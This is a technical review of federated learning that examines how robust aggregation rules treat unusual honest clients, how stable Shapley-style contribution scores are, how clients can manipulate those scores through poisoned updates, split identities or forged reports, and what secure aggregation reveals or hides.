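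The audit covers only federations of four or six sites. It used three simple models, two of them linear and the third a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network. Larger models might produce different patterns of distance between updates. The breast cancer test set includes only 32 deaths, so its regional results are particularly uncertain. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their dataset sizes truthfully, but a dishonest hospital could exaggerate its dataset size to gain control of a weighted rule.

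### Evidence on demographic groups and rare classes

There is little direct evidence on whether protection against bad updates disadvantages demographic groups, which is a separate question from whether it discounts a hospital's updates. According to Malkani, Touat and Bouchenak observed demographic unfairness under robust aggregation on tabular datasets in 2023. Taik and colleagues cite the same work for the risk of mistaking underrepresented clients for attackers. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) found no other work that examined robustness and group fairness together.

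In the GuardFed experiments described earlier, FLTrust was much less fair than FedAvg on Adult, even without an attack. With median aggregation, the equal-opportunity gap was only 0.01 larger than FedAvg's on Adult and 0.04 larger on COMPAS.

Rare classes raise a similar concern. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined the median with privacy noise in a system that detects network attacks. The lowest detection rate for any type of attack was 0.75 times the highest without privacy noise, but only 0.21 times the highest with strong noise, when the model detected 20% of worms, the rarest type.

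They suggest that noise scatters the updates and the median then suppresses the faint signal from rare classes. But every run in their main experiment used the median, so the experiment can't show whether plain averaging would have done better. The test data also included only five worms, so the 20% is a single detection.

### When fairness weighting looks like an attack

Some federations give more influence to clients that the current model serves badly, by having each client multiply its update by its loss (or a power of it). A filter that checks only the length of updates can wrongly flag the enlarged ones as attacks.

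Several defences nevertheless filter by length. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Basharat, Bian and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that discards a set number of the shortest and longest gradients. *FUSE* (October 2026) measures how such a filter affects the clients that fairness weighting is supposed to help.

The proposed remedy is to estimate what mix of classes could have produced a client's update. The server holds 20 trusted examples of each class and calculates the update that each class alone would produce. It then looks for the combination of these reference updates, with no negative amounts, that comes closest to the client's update. Suppose there are two classes, with reference updates (1, 0) and (0, 1). An honest client with three quarters of its data in the first class and a loss of 4 would send 4 × (0.75, 0.25) = (3, 1). The server recovers the amounts 3 and 1, whose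 sum is the client's loss and whose proportions are its mix of classes.

An attacker might send (−3, 1) instead. The closest allowed combination is (0, 1), which leaves 90% of the update's squared length unexplained. FUSE first rejects updates whose amounts add up to far more than the median client's. It then uses its remaining rejections on the updates with the largest unexplained part.

The test of FUSE used ten honest clients and four attackers per round, seven kinds of attack and five random seeds. The table compares FUSE with H-nobs, an earlier method that filters updates by length. "Badly served" refers to the 20% of honest updates with the highest losses.

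| Dataset | H-nobs: badly served clients rejected | H-nobs: attackers rejected | FUSE: badly served clients rejected | FUSE: attackers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 63.3% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 35.7% | 61.1% | 1.7% | 96.1% |
| Handwritten characters | 24.0% | 66.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| News articles | 22.2% | 68.6% | 9.7% | 85.7% |

If H-nobs used all four of its rejections in every round, it rejected about 15% of all honest updates on CIFAR-10, compared with 35% of those from badly served clients. It therefore rejected honest updates at a higher rate when they came from the clients that the fairness weighting favoured.

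FUSE also protected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, under whichever attack reduced each method's accuracy most, FUSE reached 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for FLTrust, the next best. On the other datasets, it led by 3.9 to 17.1 points. Without an attack, it was 1.2 to 2.6 points behind the best method on three of the four datasets.

In one attack on the news article dataset, FUSE rejected none of the attackers but 68% of the badly served honest clients, although accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. An attack designed to imitate a plausible mix of classes reduced accuracy more, from 82.4% to 65.6% on CIFAR-10.

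The server also has to decide how many updates to reject. In a test on handwritten digits, it kept rejecting four as the number of attackers fell to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of honest clients' fairness weight that survived screening fell from 84% to 61%. A server that rejects too many updates would therefore harm badly served clients with no sign of it in the model's accuracy.

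The theory behind FUSE assumes that a given class looks the same at every client. Hospitals with different scanners violate this assumption. A consortium might also struggle to find 20 trusted examples of a very rare disease.

### Sole holders of a rare class

Contribution scores can undervalue unusual clients even when nobody is trying to detect attackers. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study "Mavericks", clients that hold all or nearly all of the data for some class. They argue that a Maverick's Shapley value is below average early in training and only about average later, even if it has more data than any other client.

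Suppose only one hospital treats a certain disease, which accounts for 10% of the test cases. In an early round, its update raises accuracy on that disease from 0% to 50% but lowers accuracy on everything else from 80% to 70%. Overall accuracy therefore changes by 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4 percentage points, so the only hospital with data on the disease gets a negative score.

This problem affects scores that the server calculates within each round, such as GTG-Shapley scores. Retraining the model without the hospital would show that it could no longer recognise the disease. The conclusion also depends on defining fairness as giving each client a share of the total score that matches its share of the data. By that standard, a client with a lot of redundant data would also score too low. The derivation relies on approximations, but simulations with one Maverick showed the same pattern.

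Including a Maverick in every round made the model worse in the long run. FedEMD instead selects clients according to how much their mix of classes differs from the whole federation's. It chooses Mavericks more often at first and less often as their classes become well represented in training. On handwritten digits, FedEMD needed 40 rounds to reach the target accuracy, while random selection needed 72. On STL-10, a set of photographs, FedEMD needed 95 rounds and random selection needed 180.

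FedEMD relies on clients to report their own mix of classes honestly. A malicious client could claim to hold data on a rare disease and so be selected more often early in training.

### Ways to protect unusual clients

One response is to mix clients before filtering them. In bucketing, the server averages the updates within small random groups and applies a robust rule to the averages, so a single unusual client stands out less. Malkani points out that bucketing needs more than twice as many groups as attackers. Four hospitals are too few, and six hospitals with one attacker would form only three groups, one of them containing the attacker. *CARVY-FL* (2026) combines deliberately mixed groups with voting, for the extreme case where different types of honest client share no classes.

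Another option is to measure results at each site. Malkani recommends this because average accuracy hid both the dominance of Centre 0 and the subtle attack on the heart data. Site-level results can show that a rule works badly for a hospital, but the federation still has to choose a better rule.

A server can also use validation data to decide which updates to accept. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with the aim of improving both robustness and group fairness. Rance and Svoboda tested a simple version that rejects any client whose update makes accuracy much less even across groups. Under an attack on CIFAR-10, it limited the increase in the accuracy gap to 0.34 points, compared with 85 without a defence. But in another toy example with six clients, it rejected an honest client with unique data, and the model was right on only 75% of that client's cases. Learning from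 new data may at first make accuracy less even across groups and only later make it more even, so a test that checks only the next round can reject a client that the final model needs.

Touat and Bouchenak propose that the server examine suspicious clients more closely. As *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* describes it, the server would identify attackers using model inversion, which reconstructs information about training data from a model. It would then favour honest clients whose data improve the representation of minorities. Model inversion would give the server some of the information that federated learning is supposed to keep from it.

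Centered clipping keeps every client but limits how much each one's update can change the model. In Malkani's audit, when every client was honest, the unweighted version was within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the breast cancer and skin data and 2.5 points better on the heart data. It protected less consistently against attacks. On the heart data, it scored 65.0% averaged over attackers and attacks, barely better than the 64.3% for plain averaging.

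*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) argues that clipping reduces the influence of unusual honest clients even when there is no attack, and calls this a robustness tax. Malkani's figures partly support this, since Centre 0 kept only 0.83 of an equal share, although the effect on accuracy was tiny. The paper proposes a rule with a dead zone, a range within which updates are left unchanged. An attacker whose update stays inside that range would also avoid the penalty, so the server would need another way to catch subtle attacks.

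Finally, a rule can guarantee every client some weight, as Fairis does. The guarantee may be very small. Under the Fairis formula, a client gets the least weight when its own fairness gap is 1 and everyone else's is 0:

$$\omega_{\min} = \frac{\eta - 1}{K\eta - 1}$$

With six clients and $\eta = 1.01$, this is 0.2%. At $\eta = (K+1)/K$, the highest value that Trivedi and colleagues recommend, it is $1/K^2$, or 2.8%. An equal share would be 16.7%.

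The guarantee also covers attackers, so the limit Fairis places on the length of each update matters too. In any round, a client can move the model by at most its weight times that limit. For example, a client with a weight of 2.8% and a length limit of 2 can move the model by at most 0.056. The same limit applies to an honest hospital that is the only one with data on a rare disease.

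## How stable are the scores, and can participants manipulate them?

A federation that pays or excludes members according to their scores needs scores that stay nearly the same when it repeats the measurement, and that members can't raise without doing something the federation wants. Pejo and colleagues tested both properties in 2025, with five clients and ten repeats of every experiment, and found poor results for both.

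### One set of clients, five aggregation rules

The stability test uses the setup described earlier, in which five clients had between none and all of their labels randomly reassigned. Under FedAvg, ADP ranked the clients correctly and GTG-Shapley did not. The researchers repeated the test with four other aggregation rules, Krum, Zeno, FedProx and FedNova. FedProx discourages local models from moving far from the global one, and FedNova corrects for unequal amounts of local training. The table shows each client's average share of the total score.

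| Rule | Score | 0% reassigned | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | ADP | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| FedAvg | GTG | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| FedProx | GTG | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.201 |
| FedNova | GTG | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| Krum | ADP | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Krum | GTG | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
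| Zeno | ADP | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| Zeno | GTG | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.187 |

GTG gave its highest score to the client with three quarters of its labels reassigned under three of the five aggregation rules. Much of this is probably noise. Under FedAvg, the clean client's score varied by 0.031 between repeats and the fully mislabelled client's by 0.025, while their averages differed by 0.014. If those spreads are standard deviations and the scores are independent and roughly normal, a single run would score the clean client higher about 64% of the time. ADP's gap between the same two clients was 0.042, with a spread of about 0.001, so one run is enough to rank them.

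ADP's ranking of clients held under FedProx and FedNova but not under Krum, where it favoured the two noisiest clients. The researchers suspect that Krum had trouble choosing because nearly all the clients were faulty to some degree. Krum's result is a single client's update, so the selected client gets a perfect ADP score in that round.

Pejo and colleagues describe GTG as comparatively robust to the choice of aggregation rule, because its scores rarely differed significantly from those under FedAvg in a statistical test. But with ten noisy repeats, the test could easily have missed a real change. It detected changes of only about 0.001 in ADP, because ADP hardly varies between runs.

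### How a defence can improve an attacker's score

In another test, four clients were honest and the fifth, the attacker, trained on flipped labels. The attacker's GTG share was 0.192 under FedAvg, 0.198 under Krum and 0.210 under Zeno, the highest share of the five clients under Zeno. These differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.04 between repeats, but there is a good reason to expect them.

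Suppose the attacker lowers accuracy by 4 points in a typical coalition under plain averaging, which gives it a GTG score of −4. If a robust rule always discards its update, adding the attacker to a coalition changes nothing, so it scores 0. This protects the model, but the score no longer shows that the attacker did anything wrong. Krum also discards all but one of the honest updates, so an honest client whose update is discarded scores about the same as the attacker.

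A server that uses a robust rule should therefore not rely on contribution scores to find attackers. ADP gave the attacker the lowest score under all three rules, but when the attacker flipped labels, its share was still between 0.172 and 0.188, compared with an equal share of 0.2. Paying participants in proportion to ADP would reduce the attacker's payment only slightly.

### Raising one's own score or lowering a rival's

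Pejo and colleagues also tested two attacks on scores under FedAvg. A client needed the server's entire validation set to raise its own score, but 1% to 3% of the set was enough to lower a chosen rival's score. Both attacks assumed that the client knew the scoring method and saw the other clients' updates before the server merged them. The researchers call this access a hypothetical worst case, though a client that hosts the server or colludes with the network provider might have it.

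These are the average changes in score in the third round of training:

| Aim | Dataset | Clients' data | Leave-one-out | GTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise own score | Adult | Similar | +0.0008 | +0.0023 |
| Raise own score | Adult | Different | +0.0016 | +0.0237 |
| Lower a rival's | Adult | Similar | Not significant | Not significant |
| Lower a rival's | Adult | Different | −0.028 | −0.040 |
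| Lower a rival's | Fashion-MNIST | Similar | −0.063 | Not significant |
| Lower a rival's | Fashion-MNIST | Different | −0.083 | −0.201 |

Although the gains in the first row are small in absolute terms, the attacker's GTG score roughly doubled and its leave-one-out score more than tripled. Self-improvement was tested only on Adult because optimising against a full set of images needed too much memory.

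Attempts to lower a rival's score worked better when clients had different data, because an update could then lower one client's score without affecting everyone's. The hospital with unusual patients is again the most exposed. But the attacker's own score fell by more than its target's, so the attack makes sense only for a competitor willing to lose money to hurt another. Repeating the attack over many rounds also increased the global model's loss until anyone monitoring it would have noticed.

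### Higher scores without the test set

Other attacks need much less information. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presented the first model poisoning attack on contribution scores in federated learning. The attacker knows which scoring method the server uses, but not the method's settings, the validation data or the other clients' updates. The attacker skips honest training and submits an update that resembles the group's expected progress.

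They tested ACE on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The five scoring methods were a Shapley approximation, leave-one-out, the accuracy of the client's own model, and two methods based on the angle between updates. By default, there were ten clients, and the attacker was the one with the lowest honest score. The table shows its share of the total on CIFAR-10 under two of the methods:

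| Scoring method | Clients' data | Honest | With ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of client's model | Similar | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Accuracy of client's model | Unequal amounts | 0.086 | 0.106 |
| Accuracy of client's model | Some classes missing | 0.079 | 0.115 |
| Angle to the merged update | Similar | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Angle to the merged update | Unequal amounts | 0.045 | 0.196 |
| Angle to the merged update | Some classes missing | 0.096 | 0.189 |

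The angle-based method was by far the easier of the two to manipulate. Under the other method, the attacker's rank improved much more than its share. On Tiny-ImageNet with missing classes, ACE moved the attacker from last place to second, but its share was only 0.108, just above an equal share of 0.1. This would matter much more for a prize based on rank than for a payment proportional to share.

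Xu and colleagues report that the attack kept accuracy within 1% of the best result, but their table shows losses of up to 1.4 points compared with no attack. In some tests with missing classes, accuracy rose by more than 3 points, probably because the attacker was no longer sending an update based on its own poor data.

The paper compared five countermeasures with random guessing. None detected the attacker better than guessing did, even though the server was given the number of malicious updates. Four of them, including Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, look for updates unusually far from the rest, and the fifth, FoolsGold, looks for clients that are unusually alike. ACE's updates were not unusually far from the rest, nor were they unusually similar to one another.

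*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack in which one client raises its score by adding a small amount of synthetic data to its training. The attack worked across several datasets, models and scoring methods based on marginal gains, without a visible loss of accuracy. Most honest clients' shares fell, while a few stayed the same or rose slightly. Under the paper's stated assumptions, the attacker has no access to the test set or to other clients' updates. But the printed algorithm uses the median of the honest updates as its reference, so it is unclear how much the measured gains depended on knowing those updates.

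### Whether improving the model is cheating

The self-improvement attack lowers the global model's loss on the server's data. Pejo and colleagues call it an attack on the fairness of the rewards, but they also write that the update "does deserve the elevated score" because it is better by the measure everyone agreed on.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If a client needs the full validation set to produce its update, the server could have trained on that data without the client's help. The server kept the data separate to measure performance on cases the model hadn't seen. After the attack, a lower validation loss no longer shows that the model will do better with new patients. A fresh test set could show whether the improvement is real, but even a real improvement would not come from the client's own records.

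What counts as cheating therefore depends on what the federation is paying for. If it wants a better model by any means, a client that finds a better training method has earned its payment, whatever data it holds. ACE is clearly free-riding if the federation is paying for access to new data, because the client contributes nothing from its records. The attack is also faster than honest training. For the model used on CIFAR-10, crafting an update took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for training honestly.

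### Splitting one dataset among several identities

A client can also raise its total by registering more than once. In the earlier example, the two hospitals with identical records had Shapley values of 3 points each. If one of them registers as two clients, each with a full copy of the records, the three identical clients get 2 points each. That hospital now gets 4 points in total and the other gets 2, although the data haven't changed.

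A participant can also gain by splitting its data between identities, without copying any of it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, describe two providers whose data are valuable only in combination, so each gets half the total. If one provider splits its data between two identities and all three datasets are needed, each identity gets a third, so that provider gets two thirds. They use this example to prove that no payment rule can both give every registered identity its exact Shapley value and remove every incentive to split. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* presents the Shapley axioms as particularly important when clients might join several times. But the axioms don't prevent participants from gaining by splitting, because they treat each identity as a separate player.

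Burnat and Davidson measured the attack's effect on payment with eight data providers and a synthetic classification task. A value of 1 means the attack did not change the provider's total payment.

| Payment rule | Split into three | Split, with near-copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per identity | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Shapley value | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value, similar data grouped | 1.61 | 0.96 |
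| Shapley value, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Leave-one-out makes splitting unprofitable here because the remaining parts can often replace the one removed, but its results varied widely between runs. Grouping similar data and scoring each group once removes the gain from copies but does nothing against a clean split, in which no two identities hold similar records. Grouping too loosely can even help the attacker, as a looser similarity threshold raised the gain from a clean split to 1.84 by merging unrelated providers.

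These experiments simulated a data market in which the buyer can compare records directly. A federated server has to rely on evidence of ownership instead, which is fairly easy to get from hospitals, because they are registered institutions, and much harder from anonymous phones. Even among institutions, a parent company might enter several subsidiaries, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls a shell company attack. A fee for each identity would also help, since every extra identity adds less than the one before. In the example with two providers, the second identity adds one sixth of the total and the third adds one twelfth.

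### Building up trust and forging reports

Under a reputation system, a client can behave well until the server trusts it and then misbehave. The trust formula of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, with a forgetting factor of 0.9, soon catches a client that turns permanently malicious. But if a client sends one bad update in every six rounds, its trust settles into a cycle between 0.67 and 0.74, so a cut-off of 0.5 would never exclude it, even if the server detected every bad update. If the server missed some, trust would be higher still. These trust values are calculated from the formula, and it would take an experiment to show how much harm such a client could do.

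Clients can forge a score more easily when the server asks them to measure themselves, as Fairis does. In the earlier example with $\eta = 1.01$, the most biased of three clients got about 9% of the weight. If it reported a gap of zero, it would get 39%, more than either of the fairer clients. Trivedi and colleagues call the reliance on honest reporting the sharpest limitation of their method. They add that authenticating a message proves who sent the score but not that the sender calculated it correctly.

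Contribution scores can have the same weakness. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that when encryption hides individual updates, only the client itself can calculate its leave-one-out score. They propose the Everybody-Else score, which rates each client using only the other clients' reports. Each client tests the model with its own update alone and with its update removed, and the server combines the results.

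Under this method, a client can't change its own raw score, but it can lower everyone else's. The server then rescales the scores to add up to the total gain, which gives the client a larger share. With the gains from the earlier example, client A would get 3.75 of the 10 points. If A falsely reported that its update alone was worth 10 points instead of 7, the raw scores of B and C would fall and A would get 4.05.

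*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that other common contribution measures are vulnerable to clients that overstate the value of their data. It proposes Truth-Shapley, a variant designed to make honest reporting the best strategy.

### Hiding or rotating the test data

Keeping the validation set secret would block the self-improvement attack in its present form, because that attack requires the whole set. Secrecy would help less against a client trying to lower a rival's score, because that attack requires only a small sample, and it would not help against ACE, which was designed to work without the data. Hiding the other clients' updates would be a better defense against the attack on a rival.

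Rotating the test data should make it harder for participants to tailor an update to particular cases. Zeno already draws its test examples after the updates arrive. But scores from different samples are harder to compare, and small samples would add noise to scores that are already unstable. None of the attack studies here tested rotation, so its benefit is unmeasured.

### Proving that a score is correct

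A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), a client uses one to prove that its loss on its own data is below a set threshold, without revealing the loss. The system was built for small models that recognise handwritten digits and human movements. The server learns only whether the client passed, which is enough to admit or exclude it but not to rank it or decide its payment.

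In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), clients send performance figures with proofs before they send their models. The server requests only the models that perform well enough, and checks that each one matches the fingerprint its client sent earlier. This also protects clients, because a dishonest server can't accept a good model and then deny that it was good.

A proof of this kind could stop a client from reporting a made-up fairness gap, but it can't show that the client chose its records honestly. A bank could calculate its gap correctly on applicants it selected to make the model look fair. A proof also wouldn't reveal that a client had split its dataset among several identities, since every part of the calculation could be correct.

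### Repeating the measurement

Repeated runs with confidence intervals would at least show when a ranking is meaningless. In the label-noise test, if the true difference between the clean and fully mislabelled clients' GTG scores is 0.014, the server would need about 32 runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Few federations would train a model 32 times to divide a payment. Repeating the sampling of coalitions within one run would take less computation, but it would capture only part of the variation.

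If the clients' score intervals overlap, the server could pay those clients equally instead of treating the average scores as exact. Repeating the runs doesn't protect against manipulation, because if a client distorts its score the same way every time, more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Paying for agreement

Some payment rules avoid using a test set by rewarding clients for agreeing with one another. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such rule. The server compares two clients' answers on the same tasks, such as labelling a set of images. It pays for each match, then subtracts the rate at which their answers match on unrelated tasks, so that a client gains nothing by giving the same answer every time. If there are no shared images, the server can compare whether each client's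 update raises or lowers each model parameter.

Suppose there are two equally common labels and honest clients are right 90% of the time. Two of them agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of the shared tasks and on half of the unrelated ones, so the expected reward is 0.32 per task. For an honest client in a group where a fraction $\lambda$ of the others reverse every answer, it is

$$E = (1 - 2\lambda) \times 0.32$$

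When 30% of the other clients are dishonest, an honest client still earns 0.13, while a client that reverses its answers loses 0.13. At 50%, both earn nothing. An older rule, Correlated Agreement, rewards any consistent relationship between two clients' answers, so a client that reverses every label can earn as much as an honest one.

The proof of the 50% limit covers two equally common labels and errors that are equally likely in both directions. With more labels, the limit depends on which mistakes people make. If all the clients swapped the same two labels, no rule based only on agreement could detect it.

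Witt and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits, where it came closer on average to exact Shapley values than Correlated Agreement did and took far less time. In a circuit-board factory test with five clients and 672 images, it rewarded a client with poor data less than the others. When clients fine-tuned language models, those that did no real training received almost no reward, and those that reversed their updates received strongly negative rewards.

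The rule still seems vulnerable to some of the attacks above. It assumes that a client that makes no effort has nothing useful to report. An ACE attacker makes almost no effort, yet its update resembles the group's, so it might agree with the others often enough to earn a good reward. The honest majority is also counted by identity, so a client could undermine it by registering several times. These are inferences from how the rule works, and both attacks would be worth testing.

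Unusual but honest clients also earn less under this rule. In the example, a hospital whose answers match the shared truth only 70% of the time would earn 0.16 per task, half as much as the others, even if its answers differed because its patients were different.

### More criteria, more targets

Kasyap and colleagues showed that attackers can target fairness separately from accuracy. Adding a fairness score helped in some of the tests by Trivedi and colleagues, but the attacker in those tests manipulated only its model and reported its fairness honestly.

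Adding a second criterion helps much less if a client can forge its score on it. In the earlier example, client A has the best performance score, 5, but a fairness score of −4. Adding the two scores with equal weights puts C first. If A could forge a fairness score of 4, it would rank first under that rule, and also under a rule that requires a fairness score of at least 0 and then ranks by performance. Strict minimums make manipulation harder only if the client can't forge the score it is weakest on.

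Using several scoring methods for the same criterion might be a better safeguard, because they seem to fail in different ways. ADP reliably gave clients with flipped labels the lowest score, while GTG did not. But ACE was especially effective at deceiving an angle-based score much like ADP. Splitting a dataset raised the total Shapley value but lowered the total leave-one-out score, so a large disagreement between the two could justify an investigation. It would not justify a penalty, because honest clients with overlapping data can produce a similar disagreement.

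There is little direct evidence on whether an attacker could manipulate several scores at once. Pejo studied what the four criteria measure, but not whether participants can manipulate the scores. The attacker that tried to evade RepGuard's three-part trust score did no better than an ordinary attacker, but it was trying to plant a backdoor, which forces its model to behave unusually. A client that only wants a larger payment doesn't have to do this, so it may find it much easier to get good scores on several criteria.

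## What must the server see to compute the scores, and what does that cost in privacy?

Most of the scores described so far require the server to read each client's update and to have suitable test data. Reading updates weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. According to *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an attacker with access to updates may be able to reconstruct training records, tell whether a particular record was used, or learn general properties of a client's data.

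### What each criterion needs

To measure a client's effect on the global model, the server needs the client's update, so that it can build models with and without it. It also needs test cases, and what those must include depends on the criterion:

| Measure | Correct answers | Sensitive attribute | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| Parity gap | No | Yes | No |
| Equal-opportunity gap | Yes | Yes | No |
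| Stability under noise | No | No | Random noise |
| Resistance to attack | Yes | No | Deliberate changes |

The server can create the altered inputs because it has the model, although only a hospital knows what faults its own scanners produce. Correct answers and sensitive attributes are harder to get. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, 2024) argues that collecting a representative test set on the server would violate clients' privacy. In its system, each client tests the model on held-back records and reports the results. But the paper also measures contributions with Shapley values, and its method for doing so still needed a central test set. It suggests that clients could donate samples or the server could generate artificial ones.

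A test set that leaves out a client's population can turn a good score into a bad one. Suppose a hospital's update raises accuracy by 20 points on patients like its own and lowers it by 1 point on everyone else. If patients like its own make up 10% of the test set, the update's score is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = +1.1 points. If the test set has no such patients, the score is −1. Fairness scores also need enough people from each group. With only 20 women in the test set and a model that selects about half of them, the standard error of the women's selection rate is 0.11, which is larger than many of the gaps worth detecting.

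### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70. For one model parameter, they send:

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
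| A | 3 | +50 + 20 | 73 |
| B | 5 | −50 + 70 | 25 |
| C | −2 | −20 − 70 | −92 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and let the totals wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value alone reveals nothing about the update.

The server can still average the updates, but it can test only the old global model and the new one. In the earlier example where A, B and C together gained 10 points of accuracy, it would have the total but no way to divide it among them. Krum, FLTrust and ProDiGy also stop working in their usual form, because they compare individual updates. Some robust rules can work with sums alone. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) describes one called RFA, which approximates the geometric median but needs three times the usual communication in every round. RFA limits the damage from malicious clients but does not identify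 them.

### Learning about clients from changing groups

Sums can still reveal something about individual clients if different clients take part in each round. In the example, A and B together gained 9 points, A and C gained 8, and B and C gained 7. If each pair's gain were the sum of its members' gains, those would have to be 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The Shapley values were 5, 3 and 2, so the server would rank the clients correctly without seeing any client's individual update.

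Real training is messier, because improvements shrink over time and vary by chance. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, therefore use three simple rules:

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its participants each gain a point.
- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, its participants each lose a point.
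- If a round makes the model worse, its participants each lose a point.

Suppose A and B improve the model by 3 points in the first round, B and C by 1 in the second, and A and C by 2 in the third. The third round improved the model more than the second, so A and C each add one to their scores, while B and C each lose one. A finishes with a score of 1, C with 0 and B with −1.

The tests covered federations of 5, 25 and 100 clients, with 2, 5 and 10 respectively taking part in each round. Each client had a different share of its labels randomly reassigned. After 100 rounds, the rules ranked the clients by label quality better than guessing in all twelve combinations of federation size, dataset and model, though less accurately in larger federations. A single attacker that reversed its updates finished 23 to 27 points below the honest average in a group of five, but only 1.4 to 5 points below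 it in a group of 100. Free-riders that sent empty updates were harder to spot. When two of 25 clients were free-riders, they scored slightly higher than the honest clients in one of four tests.

This is both a scoring method and a privacy leak. A server could use the ranking to weight or pay clients. Anyone else who had a small test set and knew which clients took part in each round could use the ranking to find out which hospital keeps the worst records. The researchers call the leak "a bug, rather than a feature" and ask whether data-protection law should cover it.

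Suggested ways to prevent this include hiding who took part or having every client take part in every round. Many hospital federations already include every client in every round, so this method can neither expose nor score their members. In the experiments, the clients had similar data apart from the wrong labels. With non-IID data, the rules might misclassify a hospital with unusual patients as one with bad records.

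### Workarounds and the trust they require

| Workaround | What the server sees | What the federation must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test data | Artificial records, plus whatever the scoring method needs | The generator's coverage of rare cases |
| Scores computed by clients | The sum of all updates and each client's test results | Clients' honesty |
| Scoring groups of clients | Sums over small groups | The choice of groups |
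| Encrypted scoring | Scores, but not updates or test records | Whoever holds the keys |
| Trusted hardware | Scores, but not updates or test records | The maker of the chip |

Synthetic data address only the server's need for a test set. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest that clients could generate artificial test records, with added privacy noise, for the server to combine. As with GuardFed's synthetic root data, these records can't include a patient group that is missing from the real ones. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) calculates scores from the updates themselves, without test data. The scores correlated strongly with the accuracy each client's model achieved on its own. But a hospital whose records duplicate a neighbour's can have an accurate model while contributing nothing new. The method also still requires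 individual updates.

Clients can calculate some of what secure aggregation hides from the server, because each can test a model with only its own update or with everyone's except its own. Together, three clients can test all eight coalitions, but ten can test only 22 of 1,024. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' Fair-Private score averages a client's gain when it joins first and when it joins last, then rescales these averages to add up to the total. In this example, A gets (7 + 3) / 2 = 5, B gets 3 and C gets 2, which are exactly their Shapley values.

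Everybody-Else, their method from the previous section, gives 3.75, 3.25 and 3. Rearranging the formulas shows that the two methods should rank clients in the same order if every report is honest. However, A would earn 2.5 times as much as C under Fair-Private and only 1.25 times as much under Everybody-Else.

In tests with nine clients and four image datasets, Fair-Private's rank correlation with Shapley values from full retraining was between 0.83 and 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. This is a good result for so little computation. However, every client needs a copy of the server's test set, and a client needed that set to raise its own score in the 2025 attack described in the previous section. The attack also used the other clients' updates, which secure aggregation hides. Clients could also forge their reports, as with Fairis.

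Xhemrishi and colleagues' system, FedGT, looks for malicious clients by testing overlapping groups. In one round of training, it sorts 15 clients into eight groups of four, and the server tests each group's combined model on 100 images. The server treats a client as suspect if its groups tend to do badly. The groups have to be chosen carefully because if the server had the sum of the updates from clients A, B and C and also the sum from A and B, it could subtract one from the other to get C's update. In FedGT's design, no combination of sums isolates fewer than four clients, so each client is hidden among four instead of 15. The testing round needs about twice the usual communication.

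In a CIFAR-10 experiment, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. The resulting model classified 38.4% of horses as deer without a defence, 25.2% with RFA and 5.3% with one version of FedGT. On skin images, where clients had more varied data, the same version reduced the success rate of a similar attack from 38.7% to 17.7%, but it also lowered balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9% because it removed too many honest clients. FedGT only determines which clients to exclude, so a federation would need another method to set payments.

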